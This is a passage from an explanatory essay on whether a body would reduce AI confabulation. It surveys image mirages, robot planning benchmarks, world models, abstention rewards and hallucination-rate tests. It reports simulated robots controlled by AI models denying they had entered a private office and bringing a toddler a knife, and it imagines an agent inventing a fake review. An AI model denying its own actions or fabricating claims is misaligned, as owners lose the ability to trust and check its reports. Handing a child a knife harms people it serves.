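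H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A once the question Q is known, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains once the image V is also known. The difference, I(A; V | Q), is the information the image adds about the answer. If this difference is small, training does little to make the model use the image.

Suppose every training question is whether a kitchen contains a mug, and the photograph always shows the answer. If half the kitchens have a mug, ignoring the photograph adds an average of 1 bit per question to the model's loss. If 80% have one, it adds 0.72 bits, and if 99% do, it adds 0.08 bits, so a model that always predicts a mug does almost as well as one that uses the photograph. More photographs of the same kind would not change this, because the answers would be just as predictable.

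Developers usually build a vision-language model on a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. The model can therefore predict many answers before it learns to use images, which leaves little error for training to correct by improving how it uses them.

Ahmed and colleagues' other explanation is that ordinary datasets pair each question with the right image, so the loss never depends on what the model does when the image is blank or wrong. They suggest that in those cases the model answers as if it had been given the most likely image for the question. This may explain the alarming diagnoses, since people tend to collect and ask about medical images that show something noteworthy.

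To fill this gap, they paired each training question with four images: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same general kind and a wrong one from another subject. The models learned to answer only when shown the right image and otherwise to say what was wrong. The models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the blank and wrong images before this training, and for 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. Mirages from blank images disappeared, and most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind, such as a photograph of a different kitchen.

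However, the models also began to decline some questions that had the right image. In four training runs of one model, this happened between 3.5% and 25.0% of the time.

The results support missing examples as the explanation more than they support the loss. Practice with blank and mismatched images produced the improvement. Teaching the models to refuse in general did not, and neither did a training term that Ahmed and colleagues derived to penalise ignoring the image. A household robot could need the same practice, since someone may ask it about the shelf when its camera lens is covered.

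### Questions that involve no picture

All these tests concern pictures, not citations, court cases or birthdays. Asadi and colleagues say their findings apply only to tasks that combine text with other inputs. The high mirage rates they report are therefore not evidence that learning from images makes a model better or worse at questions about court cases.

Kalai and colleagues' bound also covers models trained on images, so there is little reason to expect images to help with arbitrary facts. They could help more with facts about appearance that people seldom write down, such as the usual colour of a banana.

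Comparing an existing vision-language model with a text-only one would not settle whether images reduce confabulation, because the two usually differ in other ways, a difficulty Xu and colleagues also had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A fairer experiment would train one copy of a language model on photographs with captions and another copy on the captions alone. Researchers would then ask both the same factual questions in text and accept "I don't know" as an answer. If images reduce confabulation in general, the first copy should give fewer false answers, even to questions about birthdays, without declining more of the questions it could have answered.

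### Plans for missing appliances

A robot acts on what its language model produces, so it can do damage if the model invents an object. In an example from Chakraborty and colleagues, someone tells a robot to put the knives in the dishwasher, but the kitchen has no dishwasher. If the model plans as though there were one, the robot may put the knives in an empty cabinet or press imaginary buttons on a bare wall.

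*HEAL* tested 12 language models on such mismatches in two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Each model received an instruction and a written list of the objects in the scene, with the states each could be in. It had to turn the instruction into formal goals for a planning program, such as "soap inside washing machine". Any object in the goals that was not on the list counted as a hallucination. Because the list was accurate, the errors could not have come from a poor view of the room.

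The researchers changed ordinary tasks in four ways. They mentioned an irrelevant object that was not in the scene, removed an object the task required, replaced names in the list with synonyms, or replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one that contained nothing the task required. The table gives CHAIR scores for objects in VirtualHome, as percentages.

| Model | Ordinary task | Irrelevant object mentioned | Required object removed | Synonyms in the list | Unrelated scene |
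|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.6 | 26.4 | 36.6 | 13.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

Chakraborty and colleagues report rates up to 40 times higher than with ordinary tasks, but some of the ratios in their results are larger. Qwen 14B's rate rose from 0.41% to 63.1% in BEHAVIOR, an increase of more than 150 times. These ratios depend more on how rarely the models erred on ordinary tasks than on how often they erred on the altered ones, so the percentages are a better guide.

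Some of these errors are not confabulations. A model that writes "bucket" when the list has "pail" has used the wrong label for an object that is there, and this kind of error produced Claude's highest score. When the robot's instruction was not to bump into a nonexistent printer, one model added the goal of not touching the printer. This counted as a hallucination, but it is closer to following a pointless instruction than to claiming that the printer exists.

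The unrelated scenes give clearer evidence. When told to put a book on the shelf in a scene with only a scanner, a table and a floor, a model produced a goal with a book on a shelf. Written reasoning from two smaller models shows how this can happen. In one case, the reasoning correctly stated that the washing machine was not on the list and called this "a problem", but then followed what the instruction implied and suggested that the machine might be part of the scene anyway.

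Models that avoided mentioning absent objects still sometimes made poor plans. When the washing machine was missing, one model turned on the shower. Another correctly stated that there was no cat to stroke, then decided to pick up some clothes. When the scene was unrelated to the task and a response mentioned no absent object, the model should always have declined the task or given an empty plan. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 74% of these responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 66% and Llama 3.3 70B in 19%. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may refuse more reliably.

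#### Pictures, text and corrections

In a smaller experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues gave three vision-language models the scene as an image, a text list, or both. Every instruction mentioned an irrelevant object that was not in the scene. The table shows how often the models' goals included that object.

| Model | Image only | Text only | Image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 7B | 31.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
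| Llama Vision 11B | 46.9% | 41.5% | 36.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.7% | 33.0% | 24.1% |

For all three, a written list worked better than an image, and the combination worked best. The simulator supplied a complete and correct list, whereas the models had to work out the contents of the image themselves, so this result does not show that text is better evidence about a room. A real robot would have to get such a list from its own cameras. Its errors in recognising objects would then appear in the list, and comparing the list with the image would be less of an independent check.

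The language models in *HEAL* wrote goals that no robot carried out, so they could never search for the washing machine and fail to find it. A follow-up experiment gives some idea of what such feedback might do. When the researchers told Llama 3 8B only that its response was inconsistent with the scene, the share of irrelevant absent objects it included fell from 60.5% to 46.0%. When they named the absent objects, the share fell to zero. In unrelated scenes, however, the rate was still 25.4% after they named the absent objects.

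A closed loop could therefore correct many of these errors if it identifies what is missing. In the experiment, the researchers supplied this information, but a robot on its own would have to search the room and conclude that there is no washing machine.

### A robot that denies entering an office

A robot can also say something that contradicts the evidence it has. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always responded well when asked in text what they would do, but did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, even though it knew or suspected that it had.

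The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these numbers do not estimate how often household robots would do such things. Not all of the numbers measure confabulation.

Bringing a toddler a knife is an action, not a false statement. The researchers attribute much of the difference between the text and robot versions to models failing to understand their surroundings. A model might mistake the knife for a spoon, or it might recognise the knife but not consider who will receive it. If the robot then told the parents that it had brought a spoon, the statement would be an honest error in the first case and a lie in the second.

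The denials are more serious for the argument about embodiment. What to call one depends on what the model had to go on:

| Before denying that it entered the office, the model | The denial is |
|---|---|
| mistook the office for a corridor | a misperception |
| had no evidence of where it had been, but answered anyway | a confabulation |
| suspected that it had entered | at best an overconfident claim, and a lie if it meant to mislead |
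| knew that it had entered | a lie, if it meant to mislead |

The 62 cases belong in the last two rows, but the figure combines the two. A model whose experience left it uncertain whether it had entered an office could say, "I may have gone into the office." A flat denial hides that uncertainty. More or better cameras would not solve this problem, because the model already had evidence against its denial.

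A language model that controls a robot has evidence about its own actions, such as which rooms it entered, and it may have reason to deny some of them. A text-trained model without a body can invent a visit to a room, but it has no real visits to lie about. The owner of a robot would therefore need a way to check its reports, such as a log of its movements that it cannot edit.

The difference between the two settings also affects how to interpret tests of chatbots. The text versions told the models what was happening, whereas the simulated robot had to work it out during a task. Good answers to the text versions therefore showed that the models could recognise the right course of action from a description of the situation, but not that they would recognise the situation from a robot's camera.

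### Predicted grasps that never happened

Researchers can also use robot data to train a model to predict what a robot will see. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests world models that generate video. Each model receives the first camera image and a recording of the movements that a real robot then made. It generates a video of the result, and the researchers compare this with what the real camera recorded.

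In one case, a robot reached for a piece of fruit and missed, but the model's video showed the gripper picking it up. The video looked convincing and showed the arm moving as it should, with only the outcome wrong.

The benchmark contains 335 recordings of people and robots picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. The recordings of people, and of robots controlled by people, last about two minutes each, and about 40% of the attempts in them fail. If hardly any attempts failed, a model that always predicted success would do well on the test.

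The models predicted the robot's own movements much better than the effects of those movements. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely positions matched the real video, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm of one robot, the AgiBot G2, but only 45.4 for the objects it handled. Another model, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model in the study scored higher for the arm than for the objects. The movements were part of the input, so a model could draw the arm in the right place without predicting whether the gripper had touched anything.

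Performance also fell over time. The best model, GE-Sim 2.0, scored 72.5 for whether the outcomes of its attempts matched reality during the first 30 seconds of the AgiBot recordings, but 60.3 over the whole recording. Cosmos 3 fell from 53.1 to 33.4. These models received no new images, so they built each prediction on earlier ones, like OIST's robot when it acted on its predictions alone.

#### Why a model might expect success

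People usually record demonstrations to teach a robot a task, so they have a reason to keep the good attempts and discard the bad ones. A model trained on such recordings can learn that fruit rises after a gripper closes near it, whether or not the gripper touches the fruit.

A calculation shows how strong this expectation can be. Suppose that 95% of the recorded grasps succeed, and that a slightly off-centre gripper is five times as common in misses as in successes. When the model receives a case with the gripper slightly off centre, the odds of success fall by a factor of five, from 19:1 to 3.8:1. That is still a 79% chance of success, so the most likely video shows the fruit rising.

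| Share of failures in the training data | Chance of success when the gripper is off centre |
|---|---|
| 5% | 79% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 40% | 23% |

The prediction of success is reasonable given the training data in the first row. It becomes a problem when the robot works in conditions where it misses more often, or when it treats the prediction as a record of what happened.

To avoid this bias, Duan and colleagues included failures and poor executions as about 20% of the attempts in their AgiBot training data, so that models would learn what bad movements lead to. The models still made many errors. The study does not show how much a larger share of failures would help, because the models had all learned from other data first and all received the same mixture of good and bad attempts for this robot. Not all the errors were invented successes. In one video, the model left a drawer open that the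 real robot had closed.

A robot could confabulate by reporting what its world model's generated video predicts as if it had happened. For example, it might say "I've picked up the apple" because the model predicted a successful grasp, without checking the camera. The robot would be relying on expectations from robot data, much as the text-trained model relied on expectations from text. Its report would be unfounded even though the data came from real arms handling real fruit. If the gripper was empty, checking the camera could correct the report.

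### Learning from simulated experience

Xiang and colleagues found in 2023 that experience in a simulator can improve a language model. They collected experiences in the VirtualHome simulator, turned them into written exercises, such as planning a task, counting objects or tracking where an object had gone, and fine-tuned language models on them. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, unlike methods that only give it instructions about a room, so it comes closer to letting experience change how the model uses words.

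Liu and Zhao (2024), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Embodied Environment with Imperfect World Models*, object that this method depends on people designing exercises for each task and on a simulator that closely matches the target environment. Their method, GLIMO, uses a language model to explore a simplified simulator, try out plans and write questions about what happened. The questions cover the reasons behind a decision, what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and what the agent remembers, such as where it last encountered an altar. The simulator supplies feedback to correct mistakes.

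Liu and Zhao trained several text-only models on these questions and tested them in two environments that differed from the training environments, a puzzle game with 42 tasks and a driving simulator. Performance across three benchmarks rose to 2.04, 1.54 and 1.82 times its earlier level. The trained models beat GPT-4 by 51.7% in the puzzle game and by 84.5% in the driving simulator.

This is good evidence for part of the case for embodied learning. Practice in one environment improved decisions in another, so the models did more than memorise a particular map. Liu and Zhao also give lack of direct experience as a reason language models struggle with physical reasoning.

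But these gains are in completing tasks, so a model could drive better and still make false statements, such as inventing a court case. The questions about past events come closer to testing for confabulation, because a model that had never encountered an altar ought to say so. To measure this, researchers would need to ask about things that did not happen and score the models for declining to answer.

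Liu and Zhao used tools to convert the state of the environment into text, and gave the models ready-made skills, such as changing lanes, instead of direct control of a vehicle. The models learned from written accounts of what an agent did and what happened next. This suggests that a text-trained model can gain some of the benefits of acting from text, provided the text comes from actual trials, including failed ones.

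### Whether a late body is a fair test

Supporters of embodied learning can object that most of these experiments add a camera or a body to a model that has already learned language from text. Their claim is about how a learner acquires words in the first place. These models had strong associations with "mug" and "washing machine" before they received any images or controlled a robot. If such a model mentions a washing machine that isn't there, the error may result from learning from text first and so may not be evidence against embodied learning.

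The objection clearly applies to many current robots. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that a general-purpose chat model with no robotics training can, on a good run, slowly walk a four-legged robot through a maze or move a plate from a counter to a stove. This is an impressive use of knowledge gained elsewhere, but the model did not learn the word "plate" through the robot's body.

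Ahmed and colleagues' account partly supports the objection. If earlier training on text already allows a model to predict most answers, later training is less likely to teach it to connect those answers with images. A learner that learned from words and sights together from the start would not have this handicap, but it could still learn to ignore its camera if the answers in its training were predictable enough without it.

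However, the order of learning cannot explain everything. Ahmed and colleagues added blank and mismatched images to the later training of models that had learned from text first, and this greatly reduced mirages. An embodied learner such as OIST's robot, meanwhile, may never have had to deal with a missing object. If told to push a cone that wasn't there, it might push something else, much as the language model turned on the shower.

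The world models in *WorldOracle* also complicate the objection, because they make predictions from images and movements, not from a written question. Their false grasps seem to come more from expectations about what arms and objects usually do than from habits of speech. Here too, a supporter of embodied learning can point out that these models learned from recordings of movements that people or other programs had chosen, so they never reached for a piece of fruit themselves, missed it and had to try again.

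That answer narrows the claim to learners that acquire both their language and their expectations by acting. Researchers could test this claim before any such learner is fluent, using a small system and varying the order of its training. One copy would learn words from text and then control a robot, while another would learn the same words while controlling the robot from the start. Both would receive the same sentences, number of trials and practice at saying that something is missing. The researchers would then ask each copy about objects that had been removed from the room. If supporters of embodied learning are right that the order matters, the copy that learned its words while acting should report fewer of these objects as present.

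## Reducing false statements without a body

Developers can try to reduce confabulation without a body by rewarding a model for admitting ignorance, letting it look things up or run code, or training it by trial and error in a text-based world. If such methods can greatly reduce confabulation, it is hard to maintain the strong version of the argument for embodied learning, which is that a body is necessary.

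### Rewarding "I don't know"

Marking answers only as right or wrong favours guessing, so developers can change the marks a model receives during training. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The model attempts each question several times, and training makes responses that score above the average for that question more likely and those that score below it less likely.

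Suppose a model answers two questions four times each. When asked for a stranger's birthday, it gives three wrong dates and one "I don't know". When asked for a capital city, it gives two right answers, one wrong answer and one "I don't know". The table shows how far each response scores above or below the average for its question.

| Question | Response | Right-or-wrong marking | TruthRL's marking |
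|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | Wrong date | 0 | −0.25 |
| Birthday | "I don't know" | 0 | +0.75 |
| Capital | Right answer | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Capital | "I don't know" | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Capital | Wrong answer | −0.5 | −1.25 |

With right-or-wrong marking, the model learns nothing from the birthday question because all four responses score the same. On the capital question, this marking discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong answer. Abstention can therefore only become rarer, and in TruthRL's experiments it soon fell almost to zero. TruthRL's own marking encourages "I don't know" on the birthday question and discourages it on the capital question, so it rewards the model for telling the two apart.

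With a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 0.5, which is too low a threshold for a question about a drug dose. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method by Wu and others in which the user chooses a risk score t between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1 points. If right and wrong answers still earn 1 and −1, an answer with a chance p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so the model should answer only if p is above t. With a risk score of 0.9, abstaining earns 0.8 points, while an answer with a 0.8 chance of being right earns 0.6 on average.

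*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a different rule for search agents, language models that search for information before they answer. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. Abstaining earns roughly 1 minus the agent's chance of being right, which the researchers estimate before this training begins. If that chance is 0.3, abstaining earns about 0.7 points and answering earns 0.3 on average, but if it is 0.8, answering is better.

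The estimate can become outdated. Suppose the agent improves until it answers the harder question correctly 60% of the time. Abstaining would still earn 0.7, compared with 0.6 for answering. The rule therefore lowers the reward for abstaining when the agent abstains too often. Lowering it by 0.2, to 0.5, would make answering the better choice.

A model that always abstains never confabulates, but it is useless. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards like TruthRL's can push a model into an "abstention trap". Early in training, the model gets few questions right, so the attempts that most affect abstention are often a mix of wrong answers and "I don't know". Training therefore keeps reinforcing abstention before the model has discovered which questions it can answer.

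A drop in wrong answers is hard to interpret without knowing the model's coverage, the share of questions it answers. If a model abstains on 20 questions, each of which it had a 40% chance of getting right, it avoids 12 wrong answers and loses 8 right ones on average. TIAR attributes a 19.1% reduction in hallucination to three-way marking. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" in several models. Moderate rewards greatly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. Developers can therefore partly control how often a model makes false statements by changing how they reward abstention.

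Abstention training does not give a model the facts it lacks. A text-trained model that learns to say "I can't see your kitchen" no longer confabulates about a red mug in the kitchen, but the person asking still doesn't know whether there is one.

### Looking things up and running code

A model that can look things up can answer some questions it would otherwise have to decline. In 2022, Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between writing out its reasoning and taking actions such as searching Wikipedia. They compared it with the same model reasoning from memory on questions that require facts from more than one article. They then examined 50 right and 50 wrong answers from each method. Of the wrong answers, 56% of those from memory were due to invented facts or reasoning, compared with none of those from ReAct. Among the right answers, 14% of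 those from memory relied on something invented, compared with 6% of those from ReAct.

ReAct was nevertheless right slightly less often overall, 27.4% of the time against 29.4%. Nearly half of its failures came from faulty reasoning, such as repeating the same steps, and about a quarter came from searches that found nothing useful. Looking things up reduced confabulation but did not raise the score, because other kinds of failure largely replaced invention.

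Running code helps a model with facts that follow from rules, such as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but not with arbitrary ones, such as a stranger's birthday. The code also answers only the question the model wrote it to answer.

A search also depends on the model knowing what to search for. In an example from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a user asks about "MCP" (Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software). A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. It would have confabulated before searching, and the results might not reveal the mistake.

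If a search finds nothing, the agent still has to say so, and *To Answer or to Abstain* argues that the usual right-or-wrong reward does not teach it to do this.

Some newer tests penalise models for making things up even when they have the relevant documents. In one of Artificial Analysis' evaluations, a legal test listed on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, an agent works on 120 tasks using case documents. Graders check the work against those documents and give no credit if it contains a single material hallucination, even when it meets every other requirement.

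For things nobody has written about, such as the red mug, a model could request a picture from a kitchen security camera, as long as somebody had pointed it at the right shelf.

### Learning by trial and error in a text world

In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, an early study of functional grounding in language models, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) trained a model on the results of its own actions. This training changed the model itself, whereas a search result can correct one answer without changing the model.

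The researchers used Flan-T5, a small language model with 780 million parameters, and BabyAI-Text, a game in which a room and its objects exist only as written descriptions. At each step, the model receives a goal, a list of six possible actions, its last two actions and its last three observations. The six actions are "turn left", "turn right", "go forward", "pick up", "drop" and "toggle", which opens a door if the model has the right key.

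The researchers calculate how likely the model is to produce the words of each action, instead of having it write a reply. They convert the results into probabilities and pick an action at random according to them. The game then returns a new description. The model earns a reward when it achieves its goal, and training makes the actions that led there more likely. How the model uses "turn left" therefore comes to depend on what turning left does in the room, as well as on how people write about it.

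The model learned to go to objects, pick them up, put one next to another, carry out two instructions in order and unlock doors, all in rooms with eight irrelevant objects. It succeeded 80% of the time after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. A version without most of the earlier training on text was still below 20% success after 1.5 million steps. In this case, learning from text first made learning from acting much easier, whereas supporters of embodied learning recommend the reverse order.

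Carta and colleagues also tested whether a model learns better by acting than by watching. They trained copies of the model on 400,000 recorded steps from a program that always reached the right object. These copies succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 82% for a model that learned by acting for the same number of steps. When the objects had invented names, the rates were 63% and 74%. This supports the claim that acting teaches something watching does not, although the recordings contained no failures to learn from. It also shows that a learner can gain this advantage without a body.

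The model could not always apply what it had learned to new wording or new tasks. Unfamiliar nouns such as "tree" made no difference, and invented names such as "faze dax" lowered success by only 13%. But when the researchers replaced the actions with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", success fell by 87%, to 0.12, compared with 0.01 before training. On a new combination of familiar tasks, picking up one object and then another, the model scored 0.12, compared with 0.07 before training. When the researchers translated the simplest task into French, the model succeeded 2% of the time, below the 30% that random actions achieved.

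The model had encountered French in its earlier training and could translate simple sentences, so it did not lack the vocabulary. What it had learned by acting was tied to particular English words. Liu and Zhao later found that practice in a simplified simulator improved decisions in somewhat different environments, which gives some reason for optimism. Neither study measured false statements, and a model that chooses from six actions cannot make any.

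### How often leading models answer wrongly

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, regularly measures how they respond when they can't recall a fact. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The test measures what a model can recall, so its results may overstate how often the model would be wrong if it could search the web.

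The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not correct, which also include refusals and partial answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, so its wrong answers were 51% of the remaining 37%, or about 19% of all the questions.

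The next table applies this calculation to four models. The company revised the test in October 2026. The figures for the newer version also use the net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Some rows do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Version of the test | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
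|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | First | 50 | 8 | 43 | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | First | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | About 69% |

On the first version, Gemini 4 Argon gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as GPT-6 Astra, but also 13 fewer right ones. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, their net scores were almost equal, at 42 and 43. Deducting three points would give Gemini 4 Argon about 28 and GPT-6 Astra about 6, while deducting none would put GPT-6 Astra 13 points ahead.

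On the revised test, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November. Scores from the two versions of the test are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Across 86 models, scores on the new version's public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so the models do not seem to have gained much from seeing the public questions.

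GPT-6.2 Astra also has the highest score, 79, on the company's preview test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. Skill at directing physical action evidently does not make a model answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. This is only indirect evidence about embodied learning, since GPT-6.2 Astra did not learn language through physical action.

Results on the first version of the test changed a lot in less than a year. When it launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The best net score in Jackson and colleagues' paper was 4.8, but GPT-6 Astra later reached 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for that model, compared with 15% for Gemini 4 Argon. Both models accept images, so a camera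 alone does not explain the difference. The test measures only outcomes, so it cannot show whether abstention training was responsible either.

A model can also have a low rate because it has learned few facts and declines to answer almost every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the first version, 1%. The rate is also an imprecise measure of confabulation, because it counts a wrong answer the same whether the model invented it or repeated an error from its training text.

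Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures a different kind of failure by testing how often models get easy questions right every time (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). The leading model, from another company, scored 92.4%. The standard is demanding because a single wrong answer counts. A model that is right 99.9% of the time on a question has about a 90% chance of answering it correctly 100 times in a row. A test that asked each question once would usually miss the error.

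None of these results strictly refutes the strong version of the argument, because no robot that learned its words by acting has learned enough language to be tested on AA-Omniscience for comparison. But they show that models without bodies can differ enormously in how often they guess.

### Whether feedback without a body is enough

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that a learner needs an environment that has consistent rules and responds to its actions, but that this environment need not be physical. They define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. They accept that prediction does not require grounding, since language models predict text very well. They argue that the other three do, because something outside an agent's symbols must determine which outcomes are better and what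 its actions change.

But they argue that none of these abilities requires a body. Programs have learned by trial and error to play chess and Go better than any person, without handling physical pieces. Systems that can use software tools get feedback in a similar way.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as embodiment. Ma and Narayanan define it as presence in physical space, so OIST's simulated robot would not qualify, although they also refer to "virtual embodiment" in their introduction. Someone who thinks a simulated body is enough might therefore agree with much of their argument.

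In one imagined setup, a language model works on the internet, keeps notes in files, writes its own tools and has to earn a certain sum of money. It could sell code fixes or small programs, find out which earn the most and adjust its plans. A person transfers money and completes identity checks for it, but contributes no ideas.

This agent would get plenty of feedback, but only some of it would depend on whether its statements were true. If it claimed that a code fix worked and the fix failed, the customer might demand a refund. If it invented a glowing review for its sales page and nobody checked, its income might rise. The agent could meet Ma and Narayanan's definition of intelligence and still make false statements. To extend their argument to confabulation, they would need to add that the feedback must reward true statements.

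The agent also depends on the cooperative person more than the example suggests. If asked about the red mug, the agent could ask that person to go and look. It would then have good evidence, but only because somebody with a body had checked the kitchen.

Defenders of embodiment object that software covers only a narrow part of the world. Ma and Narayanan discuss two philosophers' ideas behind this objection: Hubert Dreyfus's view that reality contains more information than symbols can convey, and Michael Polanyi's concept of "tacit knowledge", which people learn through physical experience but cannot put into words. Ma and Narayanan reply that frequent enough digital samples can reproduce a continuous signal, that human senses have limited resolution anyway, and that sounds and images can supply what text leaves out.

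For confabulation, whether a digital record exists matters at least as much as how much detail it can hold. A perfect recording of the kitchen from last week does not show where the mug is this morning. To find out, the agent needs a new observation, which could come from a robot, a wall camera or a person.

Ma and Narayanan concede more about physical intuition, such as a sense of how to grasp an object. They maintain that an agent in a purely digital world does not need it, and that a system could in theory learn it from images and sounds. But they accept that embodied experience may be the "only tractable way" to learn it, and that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodied systems because realistic simulations are hard to build. These concessions are compatible with the weak version of the argument.

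Hallucination rates among models without bodies range from 4% to about 69% on the same test. If the lack of a body were the main cause, these rates should be more alike. Defenders of embodied learning can reply that Gemini 4 Argon avoids errors largely by declining to answer, whereas an embodied learner could go and find out. In a kitchen, such a learner should then be able to answer more questions without making more errors. This reply does not help with questions about law or medicine, for which the learner would need to consult written sources.

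The benefits of feedback are uneven, which anyone who thinks feedback is enough has to explain. Carta and colleagues' model mastered the task in its room but did worse than chance when the same task was given in French. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the best models at scientific and robotic tasks, yet when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it gives none. Caution learned from software would have to carry over to subjects where nobody corrects the model, and so would caution that a robot learned in a kitchen.
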